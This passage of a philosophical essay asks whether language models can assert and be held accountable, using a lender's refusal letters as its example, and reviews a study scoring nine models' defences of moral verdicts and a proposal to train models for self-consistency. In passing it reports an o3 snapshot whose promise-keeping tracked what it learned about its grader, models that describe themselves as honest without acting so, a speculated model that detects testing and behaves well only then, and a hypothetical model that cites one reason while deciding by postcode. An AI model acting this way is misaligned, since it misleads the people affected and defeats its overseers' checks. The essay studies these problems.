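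### What would count as a sanction?

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that current language models cannot make assertions. They think that to make assertions, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. The outputs of a model trained only to predict text do not have this function. Further training for correctness may give them one, but they think people would still be unable to sanction the model.

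They set three conditions for sanctioning a speaker, which Williams and Bayne explain in *Chatting with Bots* (2024):

- People keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users notice which chatbots are reliable, and developers train models on people's ratings, so current models may meet the first two conditions. To show why these conditions are not enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Pressing the button doesn't punish the thermometer, because it has nothing to lose. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have anything to lose, and they see little reason to think that current models are conscious or care about anything.

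Suppose a lender discovers that its model has been writing letters that blame debts the recipients don't have. If an employee pointed out the mistake, the model would probably apologise and write a better letter, but the correction would not affect other conversations. The lender could retrain the model to make the mistake less often, or replace the model with another one.

Retraining looks most like a sanction, because it changes what the model does in future in response to its past failures. But recalibrating a thermometer does the same, and we don't regard that as a sanction. Withdrawing the model would harm its developer, who would lose a customer, but it is hard to say how it would harm the model.

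Sanctions also affect people before anyone imposes them. A loan officer checks the file today because a false letter could embarrass them next month. Something similar may be possible in a model. In the experiments on OpenAI's o3, whether a late snapshot kept its promise depended largely on what it had learned about its grader, as if the grader's approval mattered to it. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that this result does not show that losing approval would be bad for the model. The example should also worry loan applicants, who need a decision-maker that is accountable to them rather than to a grader.

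Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what listeners owe speakers. You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk away while they are in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is writing. Cooperative speakers respect what their listeners are trying to find out, which gives listeners a duty to respect them in return. Since we have no such duty to chatbots, Almotahari concludes that they don't have this respect for us and so cannot assert things as people do. But the argument depends on the claim that we owe chatbots nothing, which someone who thinks models have interests would dispute.

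Williams and Bayne treat assertion as a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about their day has not quite mastered assertion, but is doing something like it and can learn from correction. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots can do it too. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can explain and defend what it says, and may have some grasp of what it means.

This seems a fair description of chatbots, but it does not help the applicant much. When a toddler tells us something important, we usually check with a parent.

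Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes two things the applicant needs. One is responsiveness to norms, which includes adjusting and repairing claims when challenged. Leighton thinks language models already have this. The other is ownership of norms, which means treating one's claims as commitments that others can hold one to, and models lack it. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no increase in ability could make a model answerable, because being answerable is a position people give one another within a practice. Similarly, someone who knows the law better than any judge still cannot pass sentence.

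Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. For example, a law might require each model to have a fund that compensates people for its false statements. The applicant could then get some money, though whoever paid into the fund would bear the loss.

### Asserting through a machine

The usual alternative is to treat the company as the speaker. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but the request is his and he is responsible for it. Making a claim through another party is called proxy assertion. On this view, when a model writes "your debts are too high" on a lender's behalf, the lender asserts it and takes on the commitment, and unlike the model, the lender has money and a reputation to lose.

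Williams and Bayne object that most conversations with chatbots have no obvious candidate for the father's role, because no person composed or approved the reply. They accept that proxy assertion fits some cases better, such as a police department that uses AI to issue traffic fines and endorses whatever it produces, but they count its narrow scope against it as a general theory of chatbots. This objection matters much less for a refusal letter, which a particular lender sends in its own name.

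Butlin and Viebahn raise a difficulty that applies even to the police department. Some proxies only read out a script, and the claims are entirely the scriptwriter's. Others, such as press officers, can choose what to say, so they make their own claims about what their employer thinks, and the employer can sack them for getting it wrong. Software that fills in a template is like the script-reader. A language model that composes a reason is more like the press officer, except that sacking it may not be a sanction. The model may also describe a policy that nobody at the lender has adopted.

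The lender can deal with this by agreeing in advance to treat whatever the model writes to applicants as the lender's own statement. Courts may be moving towards requiring this. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees a German case as a possible sign of a broader trend of courts holding companies, in effect, strictly liable for their chatbots' statements on the companies' own websites. Companies may not be able to avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot is a third party or that only its developer is to blame.

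Accountability is harder to assign when an AI agent acts with little supervision. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, discusses an agent that published a defamatory statement about a man named Shambaugh without any human deciding what it would say. HIIG suggests that accountability in such cases may belong at the level of system design. A lender that chose to let a model write its letters can hardly excuse itself by saying that nobody picked the words.

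According to *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), a machine's output can serve as a justification only where someone accepts responsibility for it, but accepting responsibility does not supply grounds for the claim. A lender that compensates everyone who receives a false letter has accepted responsibility for its letters. That does not make the letters true, so the next applicant still needs evidence that their own is accurate.

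Liability can motivate the lender to gather that evidence if people are likely to discover false letters. Suppose applicants discover one in every hundred false letters, and the lender pays £500 each time. A false letter then costs the lender £5 on average, which may be less than it would cost to prevent one. The people in Eastside would be unlikely to discover that their letters were false, since the letters describe their debts correctly.

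### Cross-examining nine models

A lender that takes responsibility for its model's letters will get questions about them, and may let the model answer those too. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well models defend their reasons under questioning. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, so that they could score the defence and not the verdict.

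For each model and dilemma, the test had four stages:

1. The model gave a verdict in its own words. The researchers collected both the reasoning it wrote beforehand and the justification it presented to the reader.
2. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the main type of argument in each text and wrote the critical questions that go with it.
3. The original model answered the questions, once in defence of its reasoning and once in defence of its justification.
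4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately scored each defence.

The questions come from the work of Douglas Walton, who catalogued common types of argument and the ways each can fail. For instance, one question about an argument from consequences is how likely the consequences are, and one about an argument from an established rule is whether this case is an exception. The judges scored each answer on whether its claims were believable and relevant, and whether they gave enough support. They also scored each defence as a whole.

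In total, the judges produced 6,778 sets of scores, two for each of 3,389 defences. The table gives the average score from 0 to 1, the share of scored defences in which a judge found that some criterion was not met at all, and how often a model used the same type of argument in its reasoning and its justification:

| Model | Average score | Failed a criterion | Same type of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
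| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | not available |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

Most defences held up fairly well. Those that failed were usually relevant and believable but did not give enough support for the verdict. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only 2.1 per cent of scored defences. More often they weakened their claims. Defences that scored badly on support contained about 13 hedges, such as "might" and "perhaps", per thousand words, compared with about 9 in the others.

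Henselmans and colleagues found that the reasoning behind a justification was slightly easier to defend than the justification itself. In all eight models with readable reasoning, the answers about the reasoning scored higher on average than the answers about the justification, by at most about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. One possible cause is that reasoning tends to spell out trade-offs and possible problems that a reply to a user leaves out.

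Henselmans and colleagues could not rule out the design of the test as another cause. Models usually cannot see their earlier reasoning, so the researchers pasted it back in before asking about it. A model defending its reasoning could therefore draw on both its reasoning and its justification, while a model defending its justification could see only the justification.

On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each of these models reasoned with one type of argument and justified its verdict with another. Arguments that weigh actions against values were the most common type in both the reasoning and the justifications, but arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning and about 16 per cent of the justifications. A lender's model might reason from a rule about debts and then write to the applicant about the risk of default. Both could be good arguments, but an applicant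 who refuted the one in the letter would not have answered the one in the reasoning. Some of the differences may come from the labelling, since a single model labelled the arguments and many of them fit more than one type.

The two judges agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people decided the remaining cases. The scores are therefore fairly consistent, but two language models could make the same mistakes. Both judges were also among the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not seem to have favoured itself, as its own defences failed more often than any other model's and GPT-5.4 judged them about as harshly. Favouritism is harder to rule out for GPT-5.4, which came top. Llama 3.3's poor result is partly a fault of the test, because Llama often didn't follow the required format and the judges then scored the wrong text.

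The evidence about reasoning has gaps too. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, so nobody outside the company could score it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers had only the providers' summaries, which may not match the actual reasoning.

The scores also don't measure faithfulness. A model that decided by postcode could defend the 40 per cent limit just as well as one that applied it. Henselmans and colleagues report that, in another study, the same models' moral verdicts failed tests of coherence when the models acted as agents. They conclude that a model that can defend a verdict cannot necessarily keep it stable, which is close to Lance's complaint about the politician.

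A real applicant would also bring new facts, whereas the judge could ask only about facts already in the dilemma. If the applicant writes, "I paid that loan off in March," the model should concede the point. Henselmans and colleagues point out that their scoring counts such concessions as weakness, although conceding can be the right response to the person affected. But a concession helps the applicant only if it can change the decision, so a curt employee who can reopen the file is more useful than a chatbot that agrees the debts are gone but can't reopen it.

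### Training a model to keep to its reasons

Peters argued that people tend to live up to the reasons they state, and that a separate explanation program cannot make its model do the same. But when a language model gives its own reasons, they become part of its input and can affect its later answers in the same conversation. If its explanation to one applicant is that repayments above 40 per cent are too high, that sentence can affect its assessment of another file. The effect may be small, because models sometimes reach their answers without relying on what they have written.

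Developers could try to strengthen the effect through training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training language models for self-consistency. Normal training scores each response separately, so a model can give two answers that each look fine but conflict. They would also score sets of responses together, using a function φ that might equal 0 when the responses are consistent and −1 when they are not. One version of the training then tries to make this total as large as possible:

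(score on ordinary training) + λ × (average of φ)

The number λ sets how much consistency counts.

The responses can include a model's descriptions of itself. Pres and colleagues cite research in which models described themselves as having good traits, such as honesty, but did not reliably behave that way. For a lender, φ could compare the reason in a letter with the model's decisions on other files. Suppose a language model refuses everyone in Eastside and nobody else, as System B did, but its letters cite the 40 per cent limit. Among the second group of 100 applicants, 35 decisions conflict with the limit, so the average of φ is −0.35.

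Training could raise this to 0 by changing the letters to cite the address. Pres and colleagues call this self-description, and it would make the stated reason faithful. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar when they used CHIVE's results to train models to predict their own behaviour. Training could also change the decisions, so that the model applies the 40 per cent limit to everyone. This is self-alignment, which is closer to what Peters says people do.

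The lender has to choose between correcting the letters and changing the decisions, because φ is equally high either way. If it discovers a bad rule, describing the rule accurately is a first step, but applicants need the lender to change it. If the rule is good and the letters are careless, the lender should correct the letters. Changing the decisions to fit a careless letter would make the model consistent with a reason nobody chose.

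The model could also avoid conflict by writing less. "Your application did not meet our criteria" is consistent with almost any decision. Pres and colleagues recognise that training for consistency alone can produce this kind of evasion, and would combine it with rewards for being helpful and specific. They also warn that too much consistency could make a model rigid when it needs to be flexible, and that human raters may reward explanations that merely sound plausible.

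Pres and colleagues' most speculative worry is that a model under strong pressure to be consistent might develop a stable picture of itself, which it could use to recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then. They do not think this defeats the proposal, because a model that describes itself accurately should be easier to oversee and might report that it intended to deceive. That depends on the training having covered the situations in which the model would deceive, and training models to disclose one kind of hint did little to make them disclose others.

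Pres and colleagues have shown that many existing methods fit their framework, but they have not shown that a model trained this way would keep to the reasons in its letters. Even if it did, the training would have given it a habit. A commitment in Brandom's sense also requires other people who can demand an explanation when the speaker breaks it, and the lender would still have to provide them.

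### When the applicant comes back

A reason a model gives may affect the rest of the conversation, but it usually has no effect on the next one, which begins without the earlier text. Training can give a model general habits that last across conversations, such as applying a repayment limit to everyone, but it is much less suited to preserving what the model told a particular applicant.

The lender can preserve that by keeping its letters and adding the relevant ones to the prompt when someone applies again. It could also collect the rules that its letters imply and include them in every prompt. Peters objected that if engineers forced a model to follow its explanations, they would have little use for the model. This is less of a problem here, because a language model that had to apply the 40 per cent limit could still read payslips and work out what someone with three part-time jobs earns.

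A new version of the model may treat the old letters differently, even with the same prompt. Before switching, the lender could take the files of people it refused because of their debts, lower the debts in those files to below the limit, and run them through the new model. Suppose it does this for 200 people and the new model still refuses 30. Some of those refusals may have good grounds that the first letter did not mention, since a letter about debts does not promise that nothing else will count. But all 30 people may be paying off debts because of what the lender told them. The lender should find out why the new model refuses them before it switches, and someone there should have the authority to approve the loans if only the software has changed.
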